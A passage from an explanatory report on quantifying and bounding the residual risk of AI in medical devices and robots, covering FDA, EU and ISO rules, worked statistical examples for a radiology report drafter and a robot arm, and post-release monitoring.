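In the proposal with the largest effect on residual risk, FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks at release if the manufacturer monitored the device more closely afterwards. Monitoring could mean repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review samples of real cases, or looking for a decline in performance.

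Since 2024, Innolitics has argued for less study before release in exchange for more monitoring afterward. A study before release examines one version on one group of patients, and its cost can bankrupt the manufacturer, which has no revenue at that stage. Monitoring continues after release and can reveal failures nobody predicted. Innolitics sells help with both, but its argument doesn't depend on that.

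An invented example shows when the trade is reasonable. Suppose the manufacturer tests the drafter on only 60 pneumothoraces and finds no omissions, which gives an upper bound of 4.9% on the omission rate. It then releases the drafter to ten hospitals that together see 5,000 pneumothoraces a year, so they see another 299 in about three weeks. During that time the drafter could omit up to about 15. If radiologists fail to catch 15% of omissions, they would overlook about two of these. The manufacturer would learn a lot at modest risk to patients. If nobody examined the results for a year, the drafter could omit up to 243 pneumothoraces and radiologists could overlook about 37.

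So the trade depends on how quickly monitoring reveals failures, and reviewing a random sample of cases reveals them slowly. If one X-ray in 100 shows a pneumothorax, clinicians must review about 30,000 X-rays to find 299 that do, which takes 2,500 hours at five minutes each. Failures that harm patients only years later would take even longer to appear, whatever the sample size.

FDA also needs the power to enforce monitoring after release. Lenz thinks the premarket ideas fit existing procedures but monitoring may require new authority. The lawyers in the second Mondaq article go further and expect the approach would almost certainly need a change in the law. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) treats the need for new authority as an open question. Lenz adds that earlier FDA guidance already allowed data collected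 after release to settle remaining doubts about effectiveness, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to rely on it.

### The responses so far

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The Chamber broadly shares the position of industry groups that want flexibility. It supports the risk grid as a guide to evidence, but not as a new classification system or an automatic trigger for a particular route to market. It also wants FDA to confirm first that a product is a medical device, and to develop tests with manufacturers and standards bodies.

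Some of the disagreement predates the discussion paper. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, reported that AdvaMed, the device makers' association, considered FDA's existing powers sufficient, whereas the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market. When FDA later asked about monitoring AI devices, AdvaMed opposed universal requirements and warned that duplicative or prescriptive rules could undermine safety and innovation, according to MedTech Dive. The American Hospital Association suggested that detailed monitoring plans could simplify clearance. AdvaMed's position is hard to reconcile with trading lighter review before release for monitoring afterward, because a manufacturer that gets the lighter review without a firm duty to monitor has supplied less evidence.

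Companies with products in this field differ on how urgently they need new rules. Aidoc's chief executive, Elad Walach, told MedTech Dive that specific guidance would be helpful but not critical. Sharif Vakili of UpDoc praised the paper and warned that without FDA leadership, companies would face a patchwork of rules or a hasty reaction to bad actors.

FDA has not yet set formal policy on generative devices, but Rick Abramson, who directs its Digital Health Center of Excellence, has said that it aims to issue formal guidance, some of it broad and some on particular topics. On 3 November, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) still described the policy as something the agency plans to develop. Covington notes that FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance only years later, and thinks formal policy on generative devices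 could again take months or years.

### ISO's machine learning guidance

ISO/TS 24971-2, which ISO published in June 2026, explains how to apply ISO 14971 to medical devices that use machine learning. However, it excludes large language models and generative AI, so it doesn't cover the drafter.

For the devices it does cover, the evaluation of overall residual risk still follows ISO 14971. The manufacturer sets a method and acceptance criteria in its risk management plan. It then considers all the residual risks together, weighs them against the benefits of the intended use, and tells users about any significant risks that remain. This requires a reasoned judgement but not a calculated upper bound. One way to support the judgement is to compare the device with similar ones on the market, which works when many already exist, as with pneumothorax detectors that give a yes-or-no output, but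 helps little for one of the first products to write whole reports.

ISO 14971 covers every medical device, including the drafter, but the exclusion leaves the manufacturer to work out how to apply the standard to software that can invent a finding or change its wording between runs, and whose underlying model another company may replace. The manufacturer must also decide what counts as one failure in a page of text. One careful manufacturer might count every wrong sentence, while another might count only reports that could change a patient's treatment, so the two could report very different failure rates for the same software.

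A product can also fall partly within the scope. If a conventional detector identifies pneumothorax and a generative model turns its findings into sentences, the guidance is relevant to the detector. The manufacturer could then bound the detector's miss rate separately and use ordinary software to check that the text mentions everything the detector found. This design is sensible for the few most dangerous findings, though the generative model would still handle the others.

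### What the EU asks for

The EU's Medical Device Regulation applies to generative models as it does to any other device. Annex I requires manufacturers to judge that the residual risk of each hazard and the overall residual risk are both acceptable. Article 9 of the AI Act sets the same two-part test.

The regulation is more specific about evidence. The manufacturer must state how much clinical evidence the device needs, justify that amount, and evaluate the evidence throughout the device's life. European guidance on software divides this evaluation into three parts: the link between the output and the medical condition, the software's technical accuracy, and its clinical performance when used by its intended users. For the drafter, the link is easy to show because doctors already use X-rays to diagnose pneumothorax. The manufacturer can demonstrate accuracy on stored images. Clinical performance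 includes what radiologists do with the drafts, so it requires evidence that tests of the model alone don't provide.

How closely this evidence is examined depends on the device's class. Software that informs diagnostic decisions is normally in Class IIa. It moves to Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to Class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. The rule considers what a decision could lead to even when a radiologist makes it, and a radiologist who relies on a draft that misses a pneumothorax can make a fatal decision. Class III devices normally need a clinical investigation, though the regulation allows exceptions.

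EU law already lets manufacturers leave some uncertainty to be resolved after release, though less than FDA does. Manufacturers must continue to collect clinical data, and the notified body can require specific studies when it issues a certificate. The evidence at release must still support the claimed safety and benefit, so later studies can't replace a missing clinical evaluation.

The Commission's December 2025 proposal would change how the AI Act applies to devices and broadly simplify device law, including the rules on certificates, notified bodies, clinical evidence and the classification of software. The drafter's class and the evidence it needs could therefore both change. For now, the current rules apply. Michelle Tarver, who heads FDA's device center, hopes the American approach will serve as a potential model for regulators elsewhere (FDA). On residual risk, the EU needs agreed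 methods more than a new principle, and the United States lacks agreed methods too.

### Measured error rates

The drafter's 4% omission rate is invented, and the 2026 studies described earlier mostly found much higher rates. In the study by Yu and colleagues, CheXagent missed 8% to 44% of positive cases among intensive-care patients, depending on the finding. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, the lowest count of major omissions was 12 in 35 reports, which implies with 95% confidence that at least about one report in five has such an omission.

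These figures are not estimates for the products with Breakthrough designation. Sun and colleagues used an older type of generator on images from an unfamiliar source, and some of the reference labels in the other study were probably wrong. A manufacturer that trains a model for a narrow purpose and tests it on similar patients should do better. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume a low rate for a product whose manufacturer has not published one.

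A high omission rate puts an enormous load on the radiologist. Assuming that radiologists never overlook a pneumothorax that the draft mentions, they match their unaided miss rate of 1% only if

$$p \times u \le 0.01$$

where $p$ is the drafter's omission rate and $u$ is the share of omissions that radiologists overlook. With $p$ at 4%, they can overlook up to 25% of the omissions. At 8% they can overlook 12.5%, and at 44% only 2.3%. Radiologists who check that thoroughly gain little time from having a draft.

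### What 3,000 X-rays can show

Suppose the manufacturer improves the drafter and tests it on 3,000 X-rays from consecutive patients. Sixty show a pneumothorax, and the drafts mention all 60. If the cases are independent and the reference answers are correct, the exact bound at 95% confidence is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 4.9\%$$

of pneumothoraces. They make up 2% of the X-rays, so this is about 0.1% of all films. A sales brochure would probably print the smaller number, but both describe the same evidence.

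The test is also too weak to show an improvement, because the old drafter, which omits 4%, would have had about a 9% chance of passing with no omissions.

The bound per film is unsafe to carry to another hospital. In an emergency department where 4% of films show a pneumothorax, an omission rate of 4.9% affects about 0.2% of all films, double the advertised figure. The hospital in the running example has the opposite mix, with 500 pneumothoraces in 50,000 films, or 1%. It should therefore start from the 4.9% and its own number of cases. The other inputs come from different places, and some are only assumptions. (All the values are invented for this example. The last column shows what kind of source each would have in practice.)

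| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothoraces a year | 500 | Measured, from hospital records |
| Drafter omits the finding | at most 4.9% | Measured, from 60 cases |
| Radiologist overlooks the omission | at most 15% | Measured, from a study of radiologists reading real omissions |
| Serious injury follows | 8% | Assumed, from expert opinion |
| Death follows | 1% | Assumed, from expert opinion |

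The drafter could then omit up to about 24 pneumothoraces a year, and radiologists could overlook up to 3.7 of them. This gives upper bounds of 0.29 serious injuries and 0.037 deaths a year, or one death in 27 years. Each of the two measured bounds holds with 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. This doesn't cover the assumed values, such as the 1% of overlooked cases that are fatal. If the true figure were 3%, the bound on deaths would triple, and the test of 3,000 X-rays wouldn't reveal the error.

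Many manufacturers will have no study of how often radiologists miss the drafter's real omissions. The conservative choice is to assume that radiologists miss them all, which raises the bounds to about 1.9 serious injuries and 0.24 deaths a year. Using the radiologists' ordinary miss rate of 1% instead gives a bound of 0.02 serious injuries a year, but that rate is probably too low for findings the draft has omitted.

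If none of the drafts for the other 2,940 X-rays in the test reported a pneumothorax that wasn't there, the false alarm rate is at most 0.1%, or about 50 a year among this hospital's other 49,500 films. If we assume that radiologists accept a tenth of these, and that one accepted alarm in 100 leads to serious injury, perhaps from an unnecessary chest drain, false alarms add 0.05 serious injuries a year. This brings the total to 0.34.

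This total covers only pneumothorax. Pneumonia, a misplaced feeding tube and a possible tumour each need their own test cases, study of what radiologists overlook and estimate of harm. Three thousand consecutive X-rays may contain hundreds of examples of some findings but only two or three of others. If a finding occurs three times and the drafter mentions it each time, the upper bound on the omission rate for that finding is still 63%.

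## Robots controlled by learned models

Machinery engineers normally keep the systems that protect people separate from the software that performs the task. For the robot arm in the running example, this separation supports a very low upper bound on the risk of crushed hands, but it does not prevent the arm from gently handing a worker the wrong bottle.

### How a manufacturer shows that a robot is safe

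The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It requires the manufacturer to start by assessing risk, which involves defining what the machine is for, allowing for predictable misuse, and estimating how severe and how probable each injury is. The manufacturer must then reduce the risks in the same order as for medical devices, starting with safer design, then protective measures, then warnings. The regulation sets no numerical limit on the risks that remain.

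Many protective measures are safety functions, and ISO 10218, revised in 2025, gives the details for industrial robots. One part covers the robot, and the other covers its installation with grippers, fences and sensors. A protective stop halts the robot when a sensor detects someone. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops it as a person approaches, while power and force limiting allows contact but limits its force. Each function must reach a required performance level, typically PL d, which the arm's protective stop needs. The 2025 edition refers to collaborative applications instead of collaborative robots, because an arm that is harmless when holding a sponge can be dangerous when holding a knife.

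For speed and separation monitoring, engineers calculate how far away a person must be when the robot begins to stop:

$$S = v_h\left(t + \frac{v_r}{a}\right) + v_r t + \frac{v_r^2}{2a} + C + Z$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's speed, $v_r$ the robot's speed, $t$ its reaction time and $a$ its deceleration. $C$ is how far a hand can enter the scanned area before the scanner registers it, and $Z$ is the error in the measured positions. In the earlier example, a hand covered 0.6 metres in the 0.3 seconds that the arm took to stop. If the robot reacts for 0.1 seconds and then brakes from 1 metre a second for 0.2 seconds, its base travels 0.2 metres in that time. With 0.2 metres for $C$ and 0.1 metres for $Z$, the distance is 1.1 metres.

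At that distance, a worker can't reach into a crate while the arm is working in it. If the job requires this, the manufacturer has to limit the force of contact instead. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066, which ISO merged into the 2025 edition, treats the body part as a spring that absorbs the energy of the collision:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2 = \frac{F^2}{2k}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v = \frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

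The permitted speed $v$ depends on the permitted force $F$, the stiffness $k$ of the body part, and $\mu$, a combined mass that is small when the body part can recoil. For a hand, the specification uses a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre and a mass of 0.6 kg. It permits 140 newtons of sustained force and twice that in a brief impact, which is near the point where people begin to feel pain. An arm with an effective mass of 15 kg may therefore hit a free hand at up to about 1.3 metres a second. A hand pinned against the floor of the crate can't recoil, so $\mu$ becomes the arm's 15 kg. Under the 140-newton limit, the speed must then stay below about 0.13 metres a second.

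Neither calculation uses the model's failure rate, and engineers can check both with a stopwatch and a force gauge. The results hold only for the load and tool the engineers assumed. For example, a 140-newton push from a flat, palm-sized pad is unpleasant, but the same push from a screwdriver tip would pierce a hand.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

ISO 10218 covers industrial robots. ISO 13482 (2014) covers personal care robots, such as robots that fetch things around the house and wearable devices that help people walk. ISO 13482 excludes medical devices, so a hospital robot that lifts patients may have to meet medical device rules instead.

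These standards do not cover a two-legged robot in a factory. According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, ISO 13482 does not apply in industrial settings, and ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless trucks, excludes machines that must actively balance. ISO is developing ISO 25785-1 to fill this gap. In June 2026 it was at the committee draft stage, when national experts comment on a text that can still change considerably. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a component maker in the working group, says the work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which suggests completion in 2028. The arm's wheeled base stays upright by itself, so it is closer to the scope of a separate ISO working draft for other industrial mobile robots.

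The draft concerns robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power". Cutting the power, which is the safe response to almost any fault in most machines, could make these robots fall. If a robot 1.7 metres tall loses power and topples like a rigid rod, its head reaches the ground at about 7 metres a second, endangering anyone within 1.7 metres. By comparison, the arm in the force calculation had to stay below 0.13 metres a second near a trapped hand.

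The Machinery Regulation does not exempt such robots. A power interruption must not lead to a hazardous situation, and machinery must be stable enough not to overturn during use. Where the state of the art prevents a manufacturer from fully meeting a requirement, the design must come as close as possible. The regulation also permits a stop that leaves the motors powered, provided that the control system monitors and maintains the stopped condition.

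A powered stop is safe only if the balance controller keeps working. If that controller is a learned model, as it is in many walking robots, the manufacturer can no longer leave it out of the risk calculation. The robot could instead crouch before it switches off, but crouching also needs time and a working controller, and the robot has neither if it loses power suddenly.

ISO's draft, ISO 25785-1, covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It does not cover robots in homes and hospitals, or hazards from loads such as acids or molten metal. Even when finished, it would therefore offer little guidance on a humanoid that carries hot food to a patient. A second part, on installing the robots for particular jobs, will come later.

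### What speed and force limits do not prevent

A slow robot arm that stays below every force limit can still pour boiling water over someone. The separate safety layer limits the arm's speed and force, but the burn comes from the water's heat, which those limits don't affect.

Engineers distinguish this from a breakdown. The National Academies describe functional safety as focused on faults, such as a broken sensor, and point to ISO 21448, a road vehicle standard, for systems that work as intended but encounter a situation they cannot handle. The arm's model may run without any fault and still pick up solvent instead of water. Or a worker may say "leave the clamp on", but the model removes it and a heavy part slides off the bench. The scanner does not intervene because nobody is too close.

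Lifting a patient conflicts more directly with force limits and protective stops. To hold a patient who weighs 70 kg, the robot must push up with about 690 newtons, though it can spread the force over a wide area. ISO/TS 15066 permits 140 newtons of sustained contact on the chest. If the robot's total force were limited to that level, it could not hold the patient, and a protective stop that released the motors would drop the patient unless separate brakes held the arms. The manufacturer therefore needs safety functions designed for lifting, such as a brake that locks the arms and a sensor that confirms the sling is closed.

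Simple hardware can limit some of the other hazards. A barcode reader could check each crate before the arm lifts it, and an infrared thermometer could block anything hotter than 45°C. Engineers can estimate the failure rates of both without studying the model. But each check covers only one hazard, and somebody has to think of the exceptions, such as an insulated flask of boiling water that is cool on the outside.

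### Learned models inside a safety function

A manufacturer may also want a learned model to provide the protection itself, for example a camera system that recognises people behind a pallet where a laser scanner can't detect them. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, classifies learned components by their relation to the safety function (usage level) and by whether engineers have adequate methods for them (technology class). At level A the component is part of the safety function, at level B it helps engineers develop the safety system, at level C it is outside the safety function but could affect it, and at level D the design prevents it from having any effect. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I, Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for Class III.

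The arm's task model is at level D if the scanner has its own processor and a direct connection to the motor power. If the model could delay the stop, for instance by overloading a shared computer, it moves to level C. A camera system that detects people is at level A. A small network that only detects people might fit Class II, but a vision-language-action model with billions of parameters looks much more like Class III. The technical report offers guidance but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC planned its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, in three parts, with requirements in the first and guidance and worked examples in the others.

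The Machinery Regulation applies stricter rules to components that perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and to machines with such a system built in. Part A of the regulation's Annex I lists them, and a notified body must assess them. A category of machinery belongs in Part A if it presents a serious inherent risk and meets at least one further condition, such as a lack of suitable standards or uncertainty in the methods for assessing the risk. Both of these conditions seem to apply to learned safety functions.

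The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025), a certification company, notes that the term could cover only models that keep learning after sale, or also those that learned during development and then stopped changing. Most models in machines today are of the latter kind, so Part A covers either a few products or nearly all learned safety functions, depending on the reading. The text gives some support to the narrow reading, because manufacturers must assess hazards from an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour after release, which a frozen model does not have. For residual risk, however, the wide reading makes more sense, since a frozen model can also fail to detect a person in unusual clothing.

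Under either reading, the system needs an outside assessment until the European Commission lists a harmonised standard that covers learned detection of people. A frozen camera system would still fall in Part B because it detects people. According to draft minutes from the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the Commission, a manufacturer can certify a Part B product itself only by fully applying harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, it needs a notified body. In April 2026 the Commission was still preparing its first decision listing such standards under the new regulation.

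That assessment is narrower than buyers may expect. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) say that when a machine contains a self-evolving safety system, the notified body assesses only that system, not the complete machine. The notified body could confirm that a camera system detects people within 0.2 seconds even if the machine's brakes are too slow to stop it in time. The regulation leaves the manufacturer to assess how the parts work together.

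For self-evolving control systems, the regulation also requires that:

- the machine performs no actions "beyond its defined task and movement space";
- it records data on safety-related decisions by its safety software, and the manufacturer keeps the data for a year;
- people can correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

Engineers can enforce a movement space with conventional position limits. Enforcing a defined task is much harder when the robot accepts any spoken request. If the manufacturer defines the task as "fetch and carry in the workshop", handing over the wrong bottle is arguably within that task.

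The European Union's July 2026 amendment also requires the upcoming rules for high-risk machinery AI to reflect the AI Act's provisions on quality management, automatic logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* criticises the amendment for removing machinery from the AI Act's direct scope, because workers can die when protective AI fails. The concern is reasonable, but the AI Act's own high-risk rules for products would not have applied before August 2028 either. The change reduces workers' protection only if the Commission is late or writes weaker requirements.

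### A filter between the model and the motors

A scanner that stops the arm completely is a blunt tool. A safety filter instead makes the smallest change to the model's command that keeps the robot within safe limits. It uses a function $h(x)$ that is zero or positive when the robot's state $x$ is safe, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle minus half a metre. At each step the filter predicts the next state and accepts only commands that satisfy

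$$h(\text{predicted next state}) - c \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(\text{current state})$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.1, the robot may use at most a tenth of its remaining distance in one step. The margin $c$ allows for prediction errors. If $c$ is too small, the robot can come closer than planned, and if $c$ is too large, it hardly moves.

In *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026) choose $c$ from data collected while the robot operates. The robot starts with a large margin, and the software tests smaller ones with a betting score like the one in Kotte's study. In their example, the score for a margin starts at 1, rises by 5% after each step in which the prediction error stays within the margin, and falls by 45% after each step in which the error is larger. When the score reaches 20, it gives 95% confidence that the chance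 of a larger error was below 10% per step. This takes 62 steps if no larger error occurs.

With a bolder bet, the score reaches 20 in 29 such steps, the same number that the exact binomial bound requires for a 10% limit. But a single larger error would reduce the score to zero. For a limit of one in a million per step, even the boldest bet takes about 3 million steps, or 83 hours at ten steps a second.

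Unlike the binomial bound, the score remains valid when successive steps depend on each other, as they do for a moving robot. But it shows only that the chance of a large error was below the limit at some point in the past, so the designer must add a buffer for how much it may have grown since. The method also assumes the designer already knows a large margin that never fails. Trakas and colleagues tested it on simulated robots driving through corridors and mazes. For the arm, $h$ would also need the position of every hand, so if a camera mistook a glove for goods, the filter would fail too.

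### Success rates on real robots

Where the safety layer offers no protection, the manufacturer has to measure how often the model makes mistakes. Tests on real robots are small by the standards of safety engineering because a person has to reset the scene after each attempt. OpenVLA, an early open vision-language-action model from 2024, completed about 71% of 170 attempts on one robot, ten at each of 17 tasks. Assuming the attempts are independent, the exact 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 36%. Even if all ten attempts at a task succeed, the upper bound for that task is 26%.

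*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, reported about 1,800 attempts on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. The staff who ran the real attempts did not know which model was in control. A typical comparison used 50 attempts per model on each task. With that many attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on a model's failure rate is 5.8% if it succeeds in all 50 and about 20% if it succeeds in 45.

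In *RoboArena* (Atreya and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven academic institutions chose their own scenes and instructions instead of using standard tasks. They compared seven models in pairs, in more than 600 real-world episodes. This variety brings the test closer to actual use, but the result is a ranking, and the top-ranked model could still fail too often to be released.

Small samples make even the ranking of two models uncertain. If one model succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts and another in 5 of 10, a lead at least this large for the first model would still occur about one time in six if the two were equally good. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder et al., 2025) presents a test that stays valid even if researchers check the results after every attempt and stop early. The test needed up to 32% fewer attempts than earlier methods. It is useful for choosing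 between models, but a manufacturer still needs the exact binomial method or a confidence sequence to bound one model's failure rate.

Success rates are also the wrong measure of risk. Most failures in these studies are harmless, such as a gripper closing on air, and many scoring rules would count a trial as a success even if the robot knocked a cup off the table before completing its task. A manufacturer can reuse the recordings from such trials, but someone has to rescore them for dangerous events. If nobody finds one in 1,800 attempts, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous events is about 0.17% per attempt, provided the attempts are independent and resemble the work the robot will do.

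### Eight gallbladders

In July 2025, Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and Stanford University published *SRT-H*, a study of a surgical robot that learned from human demonstrations. One model chose the next step or a correction and described it in words. A second model turned those words and the camera images into movements. The robot clipped and then cut the duct and artery that lead to the gallbladder, a stage with 17 tasks. It succeeded without human intervention on all eight pig gallbladders in the test, none of which were in its training data.

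Eight successful operations out of eight support an upper bound of about 31% on the failure rate at 95% confidence, by the formula for failure-free tests. Counting the 17 tasks in each operation separately does not improve this bound. The 136 successes in a row give a bound of 2.2% per task, but the operation needs all 17 tasks to succeed, and 17 × 2.2% is about 37%. The per-task bound also assumes independence, which is far from true of tasks on the same gallbladder.

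The bound applies to pig organs on a laboratory bench, whereas a living patient breathes and bleeds, and may have scar tissue or unusual anatomy. Kim and colleagues claimed that the robot could carry out steps of an operation by itself and called this a milestone toward clinical use, but they did not claim a failure rate for patients. Surgeons injure the bile duct in roughly 3 of every 1,000 operations of this kind. To show at 95% confidence that a robot injures it no more often, a manufacturer would need 998 operations without such an injury.

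A separate safety layer would help less in surgery than in the workshop. It could keep the instruments inside a small region and limit their force, but the force limit wouldn't prevent the robot from cutting the wrong duct, since that takes no more force than cutting the right one. Stopping the robot can also be dangerous if an artery is already open.

### The robot arm, hazard by hazard

The table combines the manufacturer's evidence for the robot arm, which makes 2,000 reaches and handles 2,000 requests a year. The test results and the shares of events that cause serious injury are invented, and all the statistical bounds have 95% confidence.

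| Hazard | Evidence | Upper bound, serious injuries a year |
|---|---|---|
| The arm or base hits someone whom the scanner would detect | Component failure rates (PL d) and measured stopping distances; 30% of failures injure | 0.0006 |
| The arm closes on a hand above the scanner's beam | No hand above the beam in 1,000 filmed reaches; 5 failures in 1,000 trials with a dummy hand there; 30% injure | 0.019 |
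| The arm drops a load on someone's foot | No drops in 2,995 lifts; 1% of drops injure | 0.02 |
| The arm brings the wrong object, such as a pot of hot glue | 3 wrong objects in 1,000 real requests; 1% of wrong objects are dangerous, and 10% of those injure | 0.015 |
| A worker asks the arm to hold up a heavy part and works underneath | No tests; ten such requests a year, the arm always lets go, and 10% of falls injure | 1 |

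In the second row, the filmed reaches show that at most 0.3% of reaches, or six a year, involve a hand above the beam. The dummy trials show that the model closes on such a hand at most 1.05% of the time.

The first four rows add up to about 0.055 serious injuries a year, or one every 18 years. The scanner's row contributes about 1% of that total, so upgrading the protective stop to PL e would make almost no difference. Four of the bounds behind these rows come from samples, so they hold jointly with at least 80% confidence. That confidence level does not cover the assumed shares of injuries.

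The last row is larger than all the others together, even though the instructions forbid using the arm to hold up parts. The Machinery Regulation still requires the manufacturer to consider this use, because a worker with no free hand will predictably ask for help. The manufacturer could collect such requests and test the model on them, but it would need about 300 trials with heavy parts, without a single drop, to bring this row down to 0.01. It could instead fit motors too weak to lift more than 5 kg. If a falling part of that weight seriously injures someone in 0.1% of cases instead of 10%, the bound drops to 0.01 even if the arm drops every part, though the workshop has to move its heavier goods some other way.

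## Keeping a bound valid after release

The drafter's 5.2% bound came from one version of the software and 1,000 X-rays from particular hospitals. Hospitals may use the drafter for years, and almost every part of it can change in that time. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, generative devices can evolve through changes to the underlying model, prompts, retrieval strategies, guardrails and user interfaces.

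Changes to the model, its prompt, the data it retrieves or the screen layout can each void the bound. Retraining changes the model's parameters. A new prompt can matter as much. In the study by Sadanandan and Behzadan, rewording a question flipped up to 37% of answers. If the drafter retrieves a patient's earlier reports and the hospital moves to an archive that supplies only the latest one, the unchanged model receives different input. A new screen layout can raise the risk if it makes radiologists less likely to compare the draft with the image. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, treat risk as a quantity that changes over a system's life rather than a fixed property of its model.

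With a separate safety layer, updating the learned model invalidates fewer of the bounds. When the robot arm's manufacturer updates the task model, the bound of 0.0006 injuries a year for the scanner's protective stop remains valid, provided that the arm's loads and top speed stay the same. The manufacturer has to re-establish the bounds on dropped loads, wrong objects and hands above the beam, because they all came from tests of the old model.

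Some of the old evidence can carry over if both versions are available:

$$P(\text{new omits}) \le P(\text{old omits}) + P(\text{old mentions and new omits})$$

Suppose the manufacturer runs both versions on 299 new, randomly chosen pneumothorax X-rays, and the update mentions every pneumothorax that the old version mentioned. The last term is then at most 1%, and the new bound is 6.2%, with at least 90% confidence that both bounds hold. Radiologists need to examine only the drafts that differ between versions.

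### Permission for changes in advance

A US manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets FDA authorize specified future changes along with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what such a plan should contain, and FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts:

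- a description of each planned change and the performance it should achieve;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination.

The plan can cover retraining to improve performance, compatibility with new equipment, or use in a specific patient group within the population the device already serves. The device must keep its intended use, and FDA wants only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. Updates may be automatic or manual, and may differ between hospitals.

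One of FDA's examples resembles the drafter. A program flags chest X-rays on which a feeding tube may be misplaced. Its plan covers retraining to catch more misplaced tubes and adding more X-ray machines. The manufacturer then uses the same images to train the program to find pneumothoraces, which the program finds as accurately as it finds tubes. That change still requires a new submission because the plan didn't include it. In another example, a manufacturer makes a planned change to ventilator software but has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so it also needs a new submission.

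These rules support a statistical bound fairly well. The manufacturer must choose the threshold before seeing the results and keep test data separate from training data. It should also compare each update with both the original device and the latest version. Comparing with the original keeps small losses from adding up over successive updates, but they can still add up across submissions. A 510(k) applicant must compare its product with the predicate as it was before any changes under the plan. However, once FDA clears an updated version in a later submission, that version can also serve as a predicate.

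If an update fails its criteria, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the update. The manufacturer may test again if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. Retesting is reasonable when someone has loaded the wrong image files, but it also gives a bad update another chance to pass. If each of two independent tests has a 5% chance of passing a bad update, the chance that at least one passes it is nearly 10%.

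FDA reviews the procedure for making changes and does not intend to re-examine changes that followed an authorized plan, although a later submission must summarize them. Al-Faruque (2024) reported in *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control* that if the plan has unresolved problems, FDA may authorize the device once the manufacturer withdraws the plan. Departing from an authorized plan can make the device illegal to sell.

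### When another company updates the model

A change control plan suits a model that the manufacturer retrains itself, but it fits poorly when a supplier can replace the foundation model on its own servers. The manufacturer can't describe a change it doesn't know about, explain how the supplier retrained the model, or delay the update until testing is complete.

FDA has not decided what to do about this. According to Arnold & Porter, FDA's August 2026 discussion paper considers options ranging from a note in the manufacturer's quality records to FDA authorization before the change, and change control plans are one possible tool. FDA also asks how manufacturers should detect supplier changes that could affect safety. A voluntary foundation model master file might include a promise to give notice of such changes.

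The manufacturer can solve most of the problem by contract. If the supplier provides a fixed copy of the model, or guarantees that a numbered version will not change, the manufacturer can test each new version before release. The plan could then specify the tests and omit the supplier's training methods, though FDA would have to accept less information about retraining than it now recommends. The supplier must also keep the old version available so that the manufacturer can roll back to it. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) lists rollback criteria among the contents of a plan.

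As a check on the contract, the manufacturer can run the same 300 stored X-rays through the drafter every night with randomness in text generation switched off. If an unannounced update alters 1% of drafts, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the 300 will change. The check only detects a change, so the manufacturer must still find out whether the drafter has become more dangerous.

### Why repeated checks break a bound

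Monitoring involves looking at the results again and again, whereas the exact binomial bound assumes a test plan fixed in advance.

The earlier plans for a 1% limit allowed no omissions in 299 cases, one in 473 or two in 628, and each had at most a 5% chance of passing a drafter whose true omission rate is 1%. If the manufacturer checks an updated drafter at all three sample sizes and stops at the first pass, that chance rises to 9.3%. With no limit on the number of checks, the drafter would eventually pass. A hospital that runs a separate test on each month's cases has a similar problem, since twelve tests, each with a 5% error rate, have a 46% chance of producing at least one error in a year.

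An anytime-valid method keeps its stated confidence however often someone checks the results. The betting scores described earlier have this property. If the true omission rate is 1% or more, every bet is fair or unfavourable to the gambler, so the expected score never rises above its starting value of 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The manufacturer can therefore check the score after every X-ray and stop as soon as it reaches 20.

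This flexibility requires some extra cases. With a moderate bet, the score rises by 0.5% after each correct draft and falls by 49.5% after each omission. It reaches 20 after 601 cases if there are no omissions. With two omissions it takes 877 cases, compared with 628 under the fixed plan.

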